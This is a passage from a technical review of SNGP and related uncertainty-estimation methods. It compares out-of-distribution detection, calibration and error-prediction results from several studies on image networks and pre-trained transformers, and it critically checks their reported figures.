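Liu and colleagues compared these two scores with the Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis distances, which they computed from the hidden vectors. The table shows their AUROCs for SNGP.

| Familiar data; OOD data | Maximum softmax probability | Dempster–Shafer | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10; house numbers | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.915 | 0.931 |
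| CIFAR-100; house numbers | 0.846 | 0.894 | 0.533 | 0.712 |
| CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100 | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.742 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-100; CIFAR-10 | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.576 | 0.804 |

The Dempster–Shafer score was clearly better for the house numbers, which are far OOD, but not for the two near-OOD pairs. The 0.984 that Liu and colleagues quote for CIFAR-10 and house numbers comes from the network with a GP layer but no spectral normalisation. SNGP scored 0.982, a negligible difference.

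The near-OOD results may arise because an unfamiliar animal can resemble two familiar ones and produce two large logits, as in the first example, which makes it look familiar under the Dempster–Shafer score. This can't be the whole explanation, because switching to the same score raised the plain network's AUROC on the last pair from 0.795 to 0.804. With the relative Mahalanobis distance, the plain network reached 0.809, slightly above every SNGP result for that pair.

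The Mahalanobis distance did much worse with SNGP than with the plain network in all four tests. When the CIFAR-100 network was tested on house numbers, the distance scored 0.533 with SNGP and 0.764 with the plain network. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks with a GP layer keep more background features, which interfere with the distance. The GP variance also depends on distances between hidden vectors, so background features could affect it too. The effect on the variance may be smaller because the RBF kernel, unlike the Mahalanobis distance, doesn't magnify the directions in which familiar inputs vary least.

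This comparison leaves out the GP variance itself, so it doesn't directly show whether the variance tracks unfamiliarity. The Dempster–Shafer formula has no variance term, so unless the logits already include the mean-field correction, its high scores show that the mean logits shrink for unfamiliar images. The softmax results do include the variance, but the mean logits could account for most of that improvement too.

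### Checks on a trained model

A developer can test for these problems without retraining the model, except in the last check:

1. Compute the kernel similarity between held-out and training messages, using the vectors exactly as they enter the kernel. Pairs of the same request type should have clearly higher similarities than other pairs. If nearly all the values are close to 0, the length scale is too short, and if nearly all are close to 1, it is too long.
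2. Compare the variance of held-out familiar messages with that of unrelated text, such as sentences from an encyclopaedia. If the two ranges mostly overlap, the variance is not a useful OOD score, even if it is far below its maximum of σ²/s.
3. Look in the code for the weight p(1 − p). If it is there, add up the weights of each class's training messages and compare the total with s/σ². If the total is not many times larger, confident examples are keeping the variance high.
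4. Take about 3,000 training vectors and compute the variance from the exact kernel, with the same weights. The matrix has only 9 million entries. Then build the random-feature version from the same vectors. If it ranks new messages very differently, the layer needs more features or inducing points.
5. Train a copy of the model without some of the request types and use those as near-OOD messages. Compute the AUROC for the variance alone, for softmax on the uncorrected mean logits, and for softmax after the correction. If the last two are equal, the variance adds nothing to the softmax score.

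## What direct comparisons on pre-trained transformers show

SNGP's best result on a pre-trained transformer comes from its developers, who tested it with BERT on requests to a digital assistant. Two independent studies, one of manipulative texts from web shops and one of standard language tasks, found much less benefit. Both measured how well SNGP's uncertainty predicts mistakes, and neither tested OOD detection.

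### BERT on requests to a digital assistant

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the supported requests in CLINC150, then used the maximum softmax probability to separate supported requests from unsupported ones. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 | 0.757 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 | 0.733 |
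| GP layer only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 | 0.831 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 | 0.880 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.1% | 0.021 | 0.938 | 0.799 |
| Deep ensemble | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 | 0.862 |
| Ensemble of SNGP models | 97.4% | 0.009 | 0.973 | 0.910 |

Plain BERT assigns higher uncertainty to a supported request than to an unsupported one in about 10% of pairs. SNGP reduces this to about 3% without losing accuracy. Its AUROC is 0.005 higher than the deep ensemble's, but that difference is smaller than the reported variation of about 0.01 between runs. The ensemble classifies supported requests more accurately than SNGP.

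Ensembling raised BERT's AUROC by 0.067, almost as much as SNGP did, even though all the ensemble's members started from the same checkpoint. For the image network trained on CIFAR-10, ensembling raised the AUROC on house numbers by only 0.001, although the members started from different random weights. An ensemble can therefore be useful when its members share a checkpoint, at least for a model of BERT's size.

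Spectral normalisation alone raised the AUROC by 0.025, the GP layer alone raised it by 0.044, and the two together raised it by 0.072, close to the sum of the separate gains. However, the theory behind SNGP suggests that neither part helps much without the other. The calibration results fit the theory better, because each part alone made the ECE worse and the combination improved it.

Normalisation alone also lowered the AUPR while raising the AUROC. The AUPR depends heavily on the requests with the highest uncertainty, so more supported requests were probably among them in this version. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 points, which fits this explanation, since classifiers are often unsure about the requests they get wrong.

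In the image networks, normalising the hidden layers barely improved results over the GP layer alone. In BERT, normalising only the pooler's weight matrix raised the GP version's AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969 and cut its ECE from 0.075 to 0.014. Some of this improvement may come from tuning. The GP layer improved calibration in the image networks even without normalisation, so its high ECE on BERT is unusual. Calibration is sensitive to the kernel amplitude, and the paper lists only one amplitude for CLINC150. If Liu and colleagues chose it for the full SNGP model and reused it for the GP-only version, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of normalisation.

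### Checking the CLINC150 figures

The SNGP paper's description of CLINC150 doesn't match the dataset. According to *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, CLINC150 has 22,500 supported requests of 150 types, with 100 of each type for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. It also has 1,200 unsupported requests. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) lists 100 of the unsupported requests for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

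Liu and colleagues instead describe 150 training sentences for each type and 1,500 unsupported requests. The dataset has only 150 sentences of each type, so training on all of them would leave no supported requests for the test. This is probably a mistake in the description rather than in the experiment. The figure of 1,500 is harder to explain, because the dataset contains only 1,200 unsupported requests.

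The discrepancy in the number of unsupported requests affects AUPR but not AUROC. With 4,500 supported requests, a detector that guesses at random has an AUPR of about 0.18 if there are 1,000 unsupported requests and 0.25 if there are 1,500. The AUPR figures are therefore reliable only for comparing models within the table.

The ECE probably covers only supported requests, although Liu and colleagues write that they measured calibration on supported and unsupported requests together. If unsupported requests were included, every prediction on one would presumably count as wrong, because no class is correct for it. Plain BERT would then be right on 79% of the combined test set, and an ECE of 0.024 would limit its average confidence to 81%. If it averaged 95% on supported requests, it could average only 20% on unsupported ones, which seems unlikely for a model with an AUROC of 0.897.

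The paper also reports a log loss of 3.56 for plain BERT and 1.22 for SNGP. For a model with 96.5% accuracy to have a log loss of 3.56, its mistakes would need to have an average log loss of about 100, which means giving the correct class a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁴. These log losses probably use a different scale or set of requests, so they are not good evidence for SNGP.

The biggest doubt concerns the plain baseline's low AUROC of 0.897. On the same dataset, Podolskiy and colleagues report 0.915 for a word-count model and 0.971 for RoBERTa with softmax confidence. One possible cause is the longer training schedule listed for the original BERT model, since Uppaal and colleagues found on other data that long fine-tuning can worsen OOD detection.

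The Mahalanobis distance is also missing from the BERT comparison. Liu and colleagues tested only SNGP, its separate parts, dropout and ensembles, because they found no well-tested implementations of other single-model methods for text. But Ren and colleagues had already reported an AUROC of 0.979 for the Mahalanobis distance with an ordinary fine-tuned BERT on CLINC150. Ren, Liu, Padhy and Lakshminarayanan co-wrote both papers. The two results come from different experiments, so they don't prove from a difference of 0.010 that the distance is better than SNGP, but they do show that a plain head can reach the same level with a better out-of-distribution score.

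### Three heads for detecting dark patterns

*Uncertainty Quantification for Transformer Models for Dark-Pattern Detection* (Muñoz, Huertas-García and colleagues, 2024) compares a dense head, a Bayesian head and an SNGP head on five pre-trained models. Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate users, such as a message that only two items are left in stock. The dataset has 2,356 short texts from websites, half of them dark patterns. About 1,500 were available for training and 471 for testing.

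Four of the five models are transformers: the large version of BERT, the text-embedding model Nomic Embed, and versions of the language models Llama 2 and Mistral. The fifth, Mamba, processes text without attention. The table shows each head's accuracy and the average time per text.

| Model | Dense | Bayesian | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 95.5%, 27 ms | 96.8%, 280 ms | 95.7%, 30 ms |
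| Nomic Embed | 95.6%, 17 ms | 96.4%, 191 ms | 95.8%, 18 ms |
| Mamba | 92.4%, 70 ms | 91.7%, 659 ms | 90.0%, 59 ms |
| Llama 2, frozen | 92.1%, 150 ms | 88.3%, 1,711 ms | 88.7%, 155 ms |
| Mistral, frozen | 94.1%, 125 ms | 94.1%, 1,457 ms | 61.7%, 132 ms |

On BERT and Nomic Embed, where training updated the whole model, the choice of head made little difference to accuracy. Chance could explain the gaps, since one percentage point is only about five test texts. SNGP took 12% longer than the dense head on BERT and 4% to 8% longer on the other transformers, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 67%. This supports the view that most of the extra time they measured came from the software.

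The Bayesian head took roughly ten times as long as the dense head because Muñoz and colleagues made ten predictions for each text. Most of this extra time is avoidable, because a Bayesian head needs only one pass through the body of the model for each text. The study's conclusion that Bayesian heads use about ten times as much energy therefore applies to this implementation rather than to Bayesian heads in general.

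### SNGP on frozen language models

Llama 2 and Mistral were too large for Muñoz and colleagues to fine-tune on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, so they used compressed versions, froze the bodies and trained only the heads. SNGP reached 61.7% accuracy on Mistral with this setup, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The dense head had a large advantage in this test. Its hidden layer of 1,024 units gave it 4.2 million weights to train, so it could learn which of the body's features mattered. SNGP's random matrix was about the same size but fixed, which left only 1,024 output weights to train. Spectral normalisation also had no effect on the body, because the body's weights didn't change.

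The remaining model was a linear classifier on random cosine features, without the part of SNGP meant to preserve distances. A fairer test would either add a trainable, normalised layer before the GP layer or compare SNGP with a dense head that has no hidden layer.

The number of trainable weights can't fully explain the failure on Mistral, though. The SNGP head on Llama also had only 1,024 trainable weights, but it reached 88.7%, slightly above the Bayesian head, which had 8.4 million parameters.

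SNGP's average variance was 0.931 on Mistral but only 0.005 on each of the other four models. If the maximum possible variance was 1, the Mistral head treated nearly every text as unfamiliar. Another possible cause of the low accuracy is therefore a kernel length scale too short for the frozen features, which would also explain the high variance.

The training settings may also have contributed. Muñoz and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for every model, which suits small adjustments to pre-trained weights. With a common optimiser such as Adam, a weight would move by only about 0.002 in one pass through the training data, which is slow for a new head with few weights. They also reduced the learning rate when progress stalled and stopped training after five epochs without improvement. Training the SNGP head on Mistral produced 46 grams of carbon dioxide, compared with 13 for the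 dense head, so the SNGP head probably did learn slowly.

The result is a reason for caution about attaching an SNGP head to a frozen language model with default settings, but it is not good evidence about how SNGP performs when the language model can adapt to the head, for example through trainable adapters.

### Accuracy at high and low variance

To test whether high variance predicts mistakes, Muñoz and colleagues compared the model's accuracy on the tenth of the test texts with the highest variance and the tenth with the lowest. Each tenth contains about 47 texts, so a single text changes the accuracy by about 2.1 percentage points.

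| Model | SNGP, highest variance | SNGP, lowest variance | Bayesian, highest variance | Bayesian, lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 95.7% | 95.7% | 74.5% | 100% |
| Nomic Embed | 97.9% | 97.9% | 74.5% | 100% |
| Mamba | 74.5% | 89.4% | 63.8% | 97.9% |
| Llama 2, frozen | 95.7% | 95.7% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Mistral, frozen | 68.1% | 57.4% | 68.1% | 100% |

On BERT, the SNGP model classified 45 of the 47 texts correctly in both tenths. This matches its accuracy on the whole test set, so sorting the texts at random would give about the same result. The equal figures mean that the variance was not useful for identifying the mistakes, although Muñoz and colleagues interpret them as "exceptional stability".

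The Bayesian head on BERT did much better. It misclassified 12 of the 47 texts with the highest variance and none of the 47 with the lowest. It made about 15 mistakes on the whole test set, so checking the most uncertain tenth would have revealed most of them.

On Llama, SNGP made about 53 mistakes, but only four were in the tenths with the highest and lowest variance. Mamba was the only model on which SNGP was less accurate in the highest-variance tenth than in the lowest, with 35 texts correct compared with 42. On Mistral, it got 32 texts right in the highest tenth and 27 in the lowest. With so few texts, both differences could be due to chance.

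Muñoz and colleagues also treat SNGP's lower average variance as a sign of more stable predictions, but the two heads' variances may not be comparable. A probability can't have a variance above 0.25, so the 0.931 for Mistral must be the variance of something else, presumably the logit. The Bayesian head's variance is the spread of ten sampled predictions. The average of 0.005 on four very different models could also mean that the training texts had reduced SNGP's variance almost to its minimum everywhere.

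SNGP's variance might miss mistakes in familiar text because many of these mistakes occur near the decision boundary, while the variance depends on distance from the training texts. Muñoz and colleagues ranked the texts only by variance, although softmax confidence would have been a more natural score for this task.

A few examples suggest that the variance may still respond to unusual text. With Nomic Embed, it was high for fragments such as "Irwin" and "tedpullin" and low for typical sales messages such as "Only a few more left!" A name on its own is odd but easy to classify as harmless, so inputs with high variance can still be classified accurately. But these are selected examples, and the study had no OOD test set to check whether the pattern holds more widely.

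### Finding mistakes with ELECTRA

In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) tested more carefully whether uncertainty predicts mistakes. They fine-tuned ELECTRA, a transformer with 110 million parameters, and repeated each experiment six times. The tasks were recognising paraphrases (MRPC), classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and labelling names in news text (CoNLL-2003).

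One of their measures is the reversed pair proportion. It is the number of pairs in which a wrong prediction looks more certain than a correct one, divided by the square of the number of predictions and multiplied by 100. For example, ten predictions with two mistakes contain 16 pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction. If the wrong one looks more certain in four of those pairs, the score is 100 × 4/10² = 4. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The score tends to rise with the number of mistakes, so it partly reflects the classifier's accuracy.

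| Method | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | CoNLL-2003, whole sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 2.58 | 1.22 | 2.35 | 2.21 |
| Softmax with spectral normalisation | 2.46 | 1.21 | 3.40 | 2.30 |
| SNGP | 2.00 | 1.02 | 2.64 | 5.06 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.88 | 0.86 | 1.96 | 2.05 |
| Mahalanobis with spectral normalisation | 1.85 | 0.83 | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.76 | 0.91 | 2.01 | 1.80 |
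| Deep ensemble | 1.68 | 0.79 | 2.05 | 1.57 |

On MRPC, where about 88.4% of predictions were correct, softmax's score of 2.58 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.75 for separating mistakes from correct predictions. At the same accuracy, SNGP's score of 2.00 would correspond to about 0.80, and the Mahalanobis distance's score of 1.88 to about 0.82.

SNGP did better than softmax confidence on MRPC and SST-2 but worse on CoLA. Vazhentsev and colleagues call the two improvements substantial, but each was smaller than the variation in softmax results between runs, which was 0.65 on MRPC and 0.28 on SST-2. On the news text, SNGP's score was more than twice as bad as softmax's. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that this is because Liu and colleagues designed SNGP to classify whole inputs rather than label individual words.

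The Mahalanobis distance did better than SNGP on all four tasks. On MRPC and SST-2 its lead was small compared with the variation between runs, but on CoLA and the news text it was clear. This may be because the Mahalanobis distance is large for a text halfway between two classes, which is far from both class means, while SNGP's variance can be small for such a text if the training data contain similar ambiguous texts. This explanation assumes that Vazhentsev and colleagues ranked SNGP's predictions by variance, as their description of the method suggests.

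Adding the confident error regulariser to the training loss improved the plain head's scores to almost the same level as SNGP's. The regulariser adds a penalty when the model is more confident about a wrong prediction than about a correct one. With this penalty, ordinary softmax confidence scored 2.02 on MRPC, 1.00 on SST-2 and 2.53 on CoLA.

Spectral normalisation contributed little in this study. Vazhentsev and colleagues applied it to one matrix in the classification head, following the SNGP paper's approach for transformers. It made softmax confidence much worse on CoLA and changed the other softmax scores only slightly. Combined with the Mahalanobis distance, it reduced the score by at most 0.04. The combination also reduced the area under a curve that tracks mistakes as the model accepts less certain predictions, by 10% on SST-2 and 4% on CoLA. These differences are within the variation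 between runs.

The small gains with the Mahalanobis distance, if real, must come from how spectral normalisation changes training in the rest of the network, because rescaling the matrix does not itself change the distance. Vazhentsev and colleagues define the features as h̃ = (W/ν)x + b, where ν is the spectral norm of W. If W is invertible, the covariance matrix of these features changes in a way that exactly cancels the effect of W/ν, so the Mahalanobis distance is the same as for x.

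The comparison favours the new methods in one respect, because Vazhentsev and colleagues tuned their proposed combination of spectral normalisation and the Mahalanobis distance with one of the measures used in the final evaluation. But the plain Mahalanobis distance needs no such tuning and still did better than SNGP.

They also estimated how much accuracy on MRPC would rise if a person corrected the most uncertain 20% of predictions. Correcting a random 20% would raise it from 88.4% to about 90.7%. Selecting the predictions by plain softmax confidence would raise it to 94.7%, by Mahalanobis distance with spectral normalisation and an extra training penalty to 95.2%, and by a deep ensemble to 95.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from using any reasonable score rather than from choosing the best one.

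### The favourable verdict in a 2026 survey

In a July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg write that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection while using about as much compute as a single forward pass. They call it one of the strongest single-model methods. However, their comparison table rates SNGP only medium to high on both, where "high" means comparable to a deep ensemble and "medium" means clearly better than softmax confidence but worse than an ensemble.

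The CLINC150 results support the claim that SNGP matches an ensemble, but with ELECTRA, SNGP scored worse than the deep ensemble on all four tasks. However, the ELECTRA tests measured how well each method detected mistakes rather than OOD inputs.

Gillis and Trappenberg cite only one source for SNGP's rating, the paper by its inventors, Liu and colleagues. The reference tests for their scale also mostly use images, such as telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. They warn that their ratings are only indicative, and they recommend using standardised test suites to independently check ratings that come mainly from a method's inventors.

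The description of SNGP as using spectral normalisation throughout the network is accurate for the image networks but not for BERT. The image results and the CLINC150 result therefore come from quite different versions of the method, and success with one is limited evidence that the other works.

In the survey's section on large language models, Gillis and Trappenberg discuss methods such as semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. They leave out SNGP, which needs a fixed list of classes, whereas a generated answer can word the same meaning in many ways. A language model with a classification head, like Mistral and Llama in the dark-pattern study, can still use SNGP.

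Ensembles could also help less with larger models. Gillis and Trappenberg cite 2025 work by Kirsch that found supposedly independent ensemble members can disagree much less as models grow. The large gain from ensembling BERT on CLINC150 may therefore not carry over to models with billions of parameters.

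## Do the scores predict errors when inputs drift gradually?

Many inputs become unfamiliar gradually. If the bank adds a telephone line, a speech recogniser will garble some messages slightly and others badly. Most of the garbled messages still belong to one of the bot's classes, so declining all of them would be wasteful. The score should rise as the bot's answers become less reliable.

Predicting errors is a different task from detecting OOD inputs. The bot may well classify a lost-card report correctly even when it is written in unfamiliar teenage slang, and it will often misclassify a familiar message such as "It still hasn't arrived". Postels and colleagues point out that a detector can flag OOD inputs without any knowledge of the classifier, but needs that knowledge to predict the classifier's errors.

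The main studies of gradual drift used image networks, mostly convolutional ones, rather than pre-trained transformers.

### Ranking errors and matching confidence to accuracy

Suppose the bot answers four messages with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and gets the first two right and the last two wrong. Its confidence ranks the errors perfectly, so the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones is 1. But its average confidence is 0.975 and its accuracy is 0.5, so its ECE is 0.475. A second bot gives all four answers a confidence of 0.5 and also gets two right. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5.

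A bank that can check only the most uncertain 5% of messages needs scores that rank messages well by uncertainty, but it needs accurate probabilities if it lets the bot block a card only when the bot is at least 95% likely to be right.

Mucsányi and colleagues use a score that depends on both the stated confidence and whether the answer is right. It is the logarithm of the confidence if the answer is right, and the logarithm of one minus the confidence if it is wrong. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 therefore scores −0.11 if it is right and −2.30 if it is wrong. On ImageNet, their replacements for softmax improved this score for all three methods they tested, including SNGP.

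Postels and colleagues measured only the ranking, because most of the single-pass methods they tested do not produce probabilities. They call this property "calibration", so their results are easy to confuse with ECE results.

Besides AUROC, they report the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). To compute it, they sort the predictions from most to least certain and find the accuracy of the first prediction, the first two, and so on. They divide each accuracy by the overall accuracy, average the results and subtract 1 to get the area. They then divide this area by the area for a perfect ordering. If four sorted predictions are right, wrong, right and wrong, the accuracies are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5. The area is 0.33, compared with 0.58 for a perfect ordering, so the rAULC is 0.57. A random ordering gives zero on average, and a negative value means the ordering is worse than random.

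### Errors on corrupted photographs

Postels and colleagues trained ResNet-50 image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested them on copies of the test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity.

They compared six single-pass methods with softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. SNGP, DUQ and DDU are designed to preserve distances, while the other three are designed to keep more information about the input. MIR trains the network to reconstruct its input, DCU trains it to tell individual images apart, and PostNet learns a flexible density for each class.

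The first two numeric columns give the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones. The last two give the AUROC for detecting OOD inputs with the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Method | Errors, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Errors, corrupted CIFAR-100 | OOD, house numbers | OOD, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
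| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.750 | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.743 | – | – |

SNGP was the only single-pass method that clearly beat softmax entropy on both datasets, but dropout and ensembles ranked errors better. Dropout with ten samples took 5.17 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.44 for SNGP and 0.36 for the plain network.

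Postels and colleagues conclude that single-pass methods detect OOD inputs well but are poorly calibrated under shift. DCU is the clearest example, because it had the best OOD scores in the table but ranked errors only slightly better than softmax entropy on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. DDU doesn't fit the pattern, because it did badly at both tasks. Its AUROC on house numbers was 0.663, whereas its developers, Mukhoti and colleagues, reported 0.979. A gap that large suggests that the implementation or training differed, so the result is weak evidence against DDU as its developers used it.

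All the networks were also less accurate than those in other studies. The plain network classified 88.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 61.0% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 95.8% and 80.4% for the wider network that Liu and colleagues used. SNGP's advantage over softmax entropy may come partly from the choice of score, since Postels and colleagues used the Dempster–Shafer score for SNGP but not for the plain network.

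The test doesn't fully separate predicting errors from detecting damaged images either. For each kind of damage, Postels and colleagues pooled all the severities, including the clean images, before computing the AUROC. Suppose half the images are clean, with 5% errors, and half are damaged, with 45% errors. A score that only distinguished damaged images from clean ones would have an AUROC of 0.77 for predicting errors, even though it couldn't separate correctly classified damaged images from misclassified ones. Softmax entropy's actual AUROC was similar, at 0.782. Computing the AUROC separately at each severity avoids this problem. Postels and colleagues also plot those results and report the same weakness in methods based on feature density.

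### Errors in road scenes

Postels and colleagues then tested semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. They applied the same kinds of artificial damage to street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. They also rendered driving scenes in the CARLA simulator, where they could change the conditions gradually. The sun was directly overhead in the training scenes. In the test scenes, it sank in small steps to 5 degrees below the horizon, and rain increased in four steps.

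| Method | AUROC, damaged Cityscapes | AUROC, CARLA | rAULC, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

DUQ did not converge on this task. In CARLA, the more realistic of the two tests, SNGP's figures are slightly lower than those for softmax entropy on both measures, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperformed softmax entropy. An ordinary network with softmax entropy therefore did about as well in CARLA as SNGP or an ensemble, and better than dropout.

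In CARLA, DDU's score was slightly worse than guessing at predicting errors. Postels and colleagues argue that hidden features contain information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. Dusk, for instance, could change the features of a road without making the road hard to recognise. Such a change raises the uncertainty given by a density score, but it affects a score based on the predictions only if it changes the logits. Postels and colleagues therefore advise against relying purely on distances or densities in feature space to judge how reliable a prediction is.

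Their second explanation is the Bayesian objection that single-pass methods leave out uncertainty about the network's weights.

A developer who mainly wants to predict errors can also train a model to estimate the classifier's error directly. *DEUP* (2021) describes such a method, which, according to Postels and colleagues, combines the density of the input with an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, its estimates had a higher rank correlation with the true error than the baselines' for every kind of damage. Density can therefore help predict errors when a model learns how to combine it with other information.

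### Confidence on corrupted images

Liu and colleagues measured the other quantity, ECE, on damaged images. Their results are much more favourable to SNGP.

| Model | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.153 | 0.258 | 0.103 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.150 | 0.268 | 0.074 |
| GP layer only | 0.100 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| SNGP | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
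| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.099 | 0.136 | 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.092 | 0.146 | 0.047 |

On corrupted CIFAR-100, the plain network was right 55.0% of the time. If its calibration error came entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 81%. SNGP was right 55.3% of the time, and the same calculation puts its average confidence at about 61%. Nearly all of this improvement came from the GP layer. Spectral normalisation helped the plain network on ImageNet but made it slightly worse on CIFAR-100.

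SNGP clearly beat the ensemble only on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, their ECE differed by 0.002, much less than the reported variation of 0.012 in SNGP's result. The ensemble was also more accurate on the damaged ImageNet images (44.9% against 41.1%) and had a lower log loss (2.82 against 3.03). Log loss depends on both the ranking and the size of the probabilities, so on ImageNet the ensemble gave better predictions overall with about the same ECE.

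These results are compatible with those of Postels and colleagues. Both groups found that SNGP improved on a plain network when photographs were damaged. They differ on how SNGP compares with ensembles, but a model can have more accurate confidence without ranking its errors better. Suppose SNGP's variance were the same for every image and its correction halved all the logits. With two classes, log-odds of 4 and 2 would become 2 and 1, and the probabilities would fall from 98.2% and 88.1% to 88.1% and 73.1%. If the plain network was overconfident, the ECE would fall, but the order of the predictions would not change.

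SNGP's variance differs between images, so it can also change how they rank by confidence. Liu and colleagues did not measure how well this ranking separates errors from correct predictions on corrupted images. They also did not compare SNGP with temperature scaling, which divides every image's logits by the same constant, so their tables don't show how much of SNGP's lower ECE comes from its variance differing between images.

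Data augmentation had a larger effect on CIFAR-10. With AugMix, the plain network's ECE on damaged images fell from 0.153 to 0.035, and its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 87.5%. Adding SNGP lowered the ECE to 0.026 and the accuracy to 87.1%. If a developer knows roughly how the inputs will degrade, training on similar damage may help more than changing the output layer.

### Microscope images

*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (Meleti and Nirschl, 2026) tested SNGP on medical images, where a change of laboratory or microscope is a common kind of drift. Meleti and Nirschl trained small convolutional networks (ResNet-18) from scratch, one set to classify white blood cells and the other to classify amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. The test images came from other collections of the same kind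 and from colorectal and heart tissue. The table shows some of the AUROCs for OOD detection, with the maximum softmax probability as the score.

| Familiar images | OOD images | Plain network | Monte Carlo dropout | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Blood cells, another laboratory | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Blood cells | Amyloid plaques (Wong) | 0.613 | 0.622 | 0.992 |
| Blood cells | Heart tissue | 0.386 | 0.495 | 1.000 |
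| Amyloid plaques (Wong) | Amyloid plaques (Tang) | 0.464 | 0.467 | 0.448 |
| Amyloid plaques (Wong) | Colorectal tissue (2018 set) | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.845 |
| Amyloid plaques (Wong) | Heart tissue | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.961 |

SNGP was much better than the other two methods at detecting images of a different kind of tissue. The plain blood-cell network was usually more confident about heart tissue than about blood cells, whereas SNGP separated the two almost perfectly. On familiar blood cells, SNGP was 98.1% accurate and the plain network was 98.4% accurate. The study did not include an ensemble.

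The second collection of plaques is closer to gradual drift, and all three methods scored below 0.5 on it. Meleti and Nirschl attribute this to the similarity of the two collections, which share the same class labels. As with the Yelp reviews, a low score may not be a fault, because the network may classify the new plaques as accurately as the old ones. A score of 0.981 on blood cells from another laboratory is helpful only if the network makes more mistakes on them than on the familiar images. Meleti and Nirschl report accuracy and ECE only for the familiar images, so their results don't show whether SNGP's confidence matches its accuracy on images from a new laboratory.

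### The nearest tests on transformers

Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, tested SNGP on a transformer using increasingly corrupted images. Their own method adapts Chen and Li's Gaussian-process attention to use random Fourier features, so computation grows linearly with input length. They trained every method on CIFAR-10 with the same transformer and tested it on 19 types of corruption. The table gives the ECE at four levels of corruption.

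| Method | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0.065 | 0.079 | 0.131 | 0.209 | 50.3% |
| SNGP | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.207 | 50.8% |
| Chen and Li's attention | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.161 | 44.1% |
| Random-feature attention | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 51.4% |

SNGP's calibration was almost identical to the plain transformer's at every severity. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results on convolutional networks, where SNGP reduced the ECE on damaged CIFAR-10 images by about a third. The difference may come from the architecture or the settings. A variance that is too small would leave the probabilities almost unchanged, and so would code that returns only the mean logits, as the TensorFlow example does by default.

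The two attention methods were better calibrated, although Chen and Li's lost several points of accuracy. Mahfoozi and colleagues also added noise to 12 of the 256 patches in a picture of a bird. The variance rose mainly around those patches, but the model still predicted "bird", so uncertainty can rise even when the prediction stays the same.

The transformer was probably not pre-trained on a large scale, since the plain version classified only 71.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. On short film reviews, the plain transformer was 77.5% accurate, compared with 93.8% for the pre-trained RoBERTa in Arora and colleagues' tests. On the study's three text datasets, SNGP's ECE differed from the plain transformer's by at most 0.003, but these tests used only familiar text.

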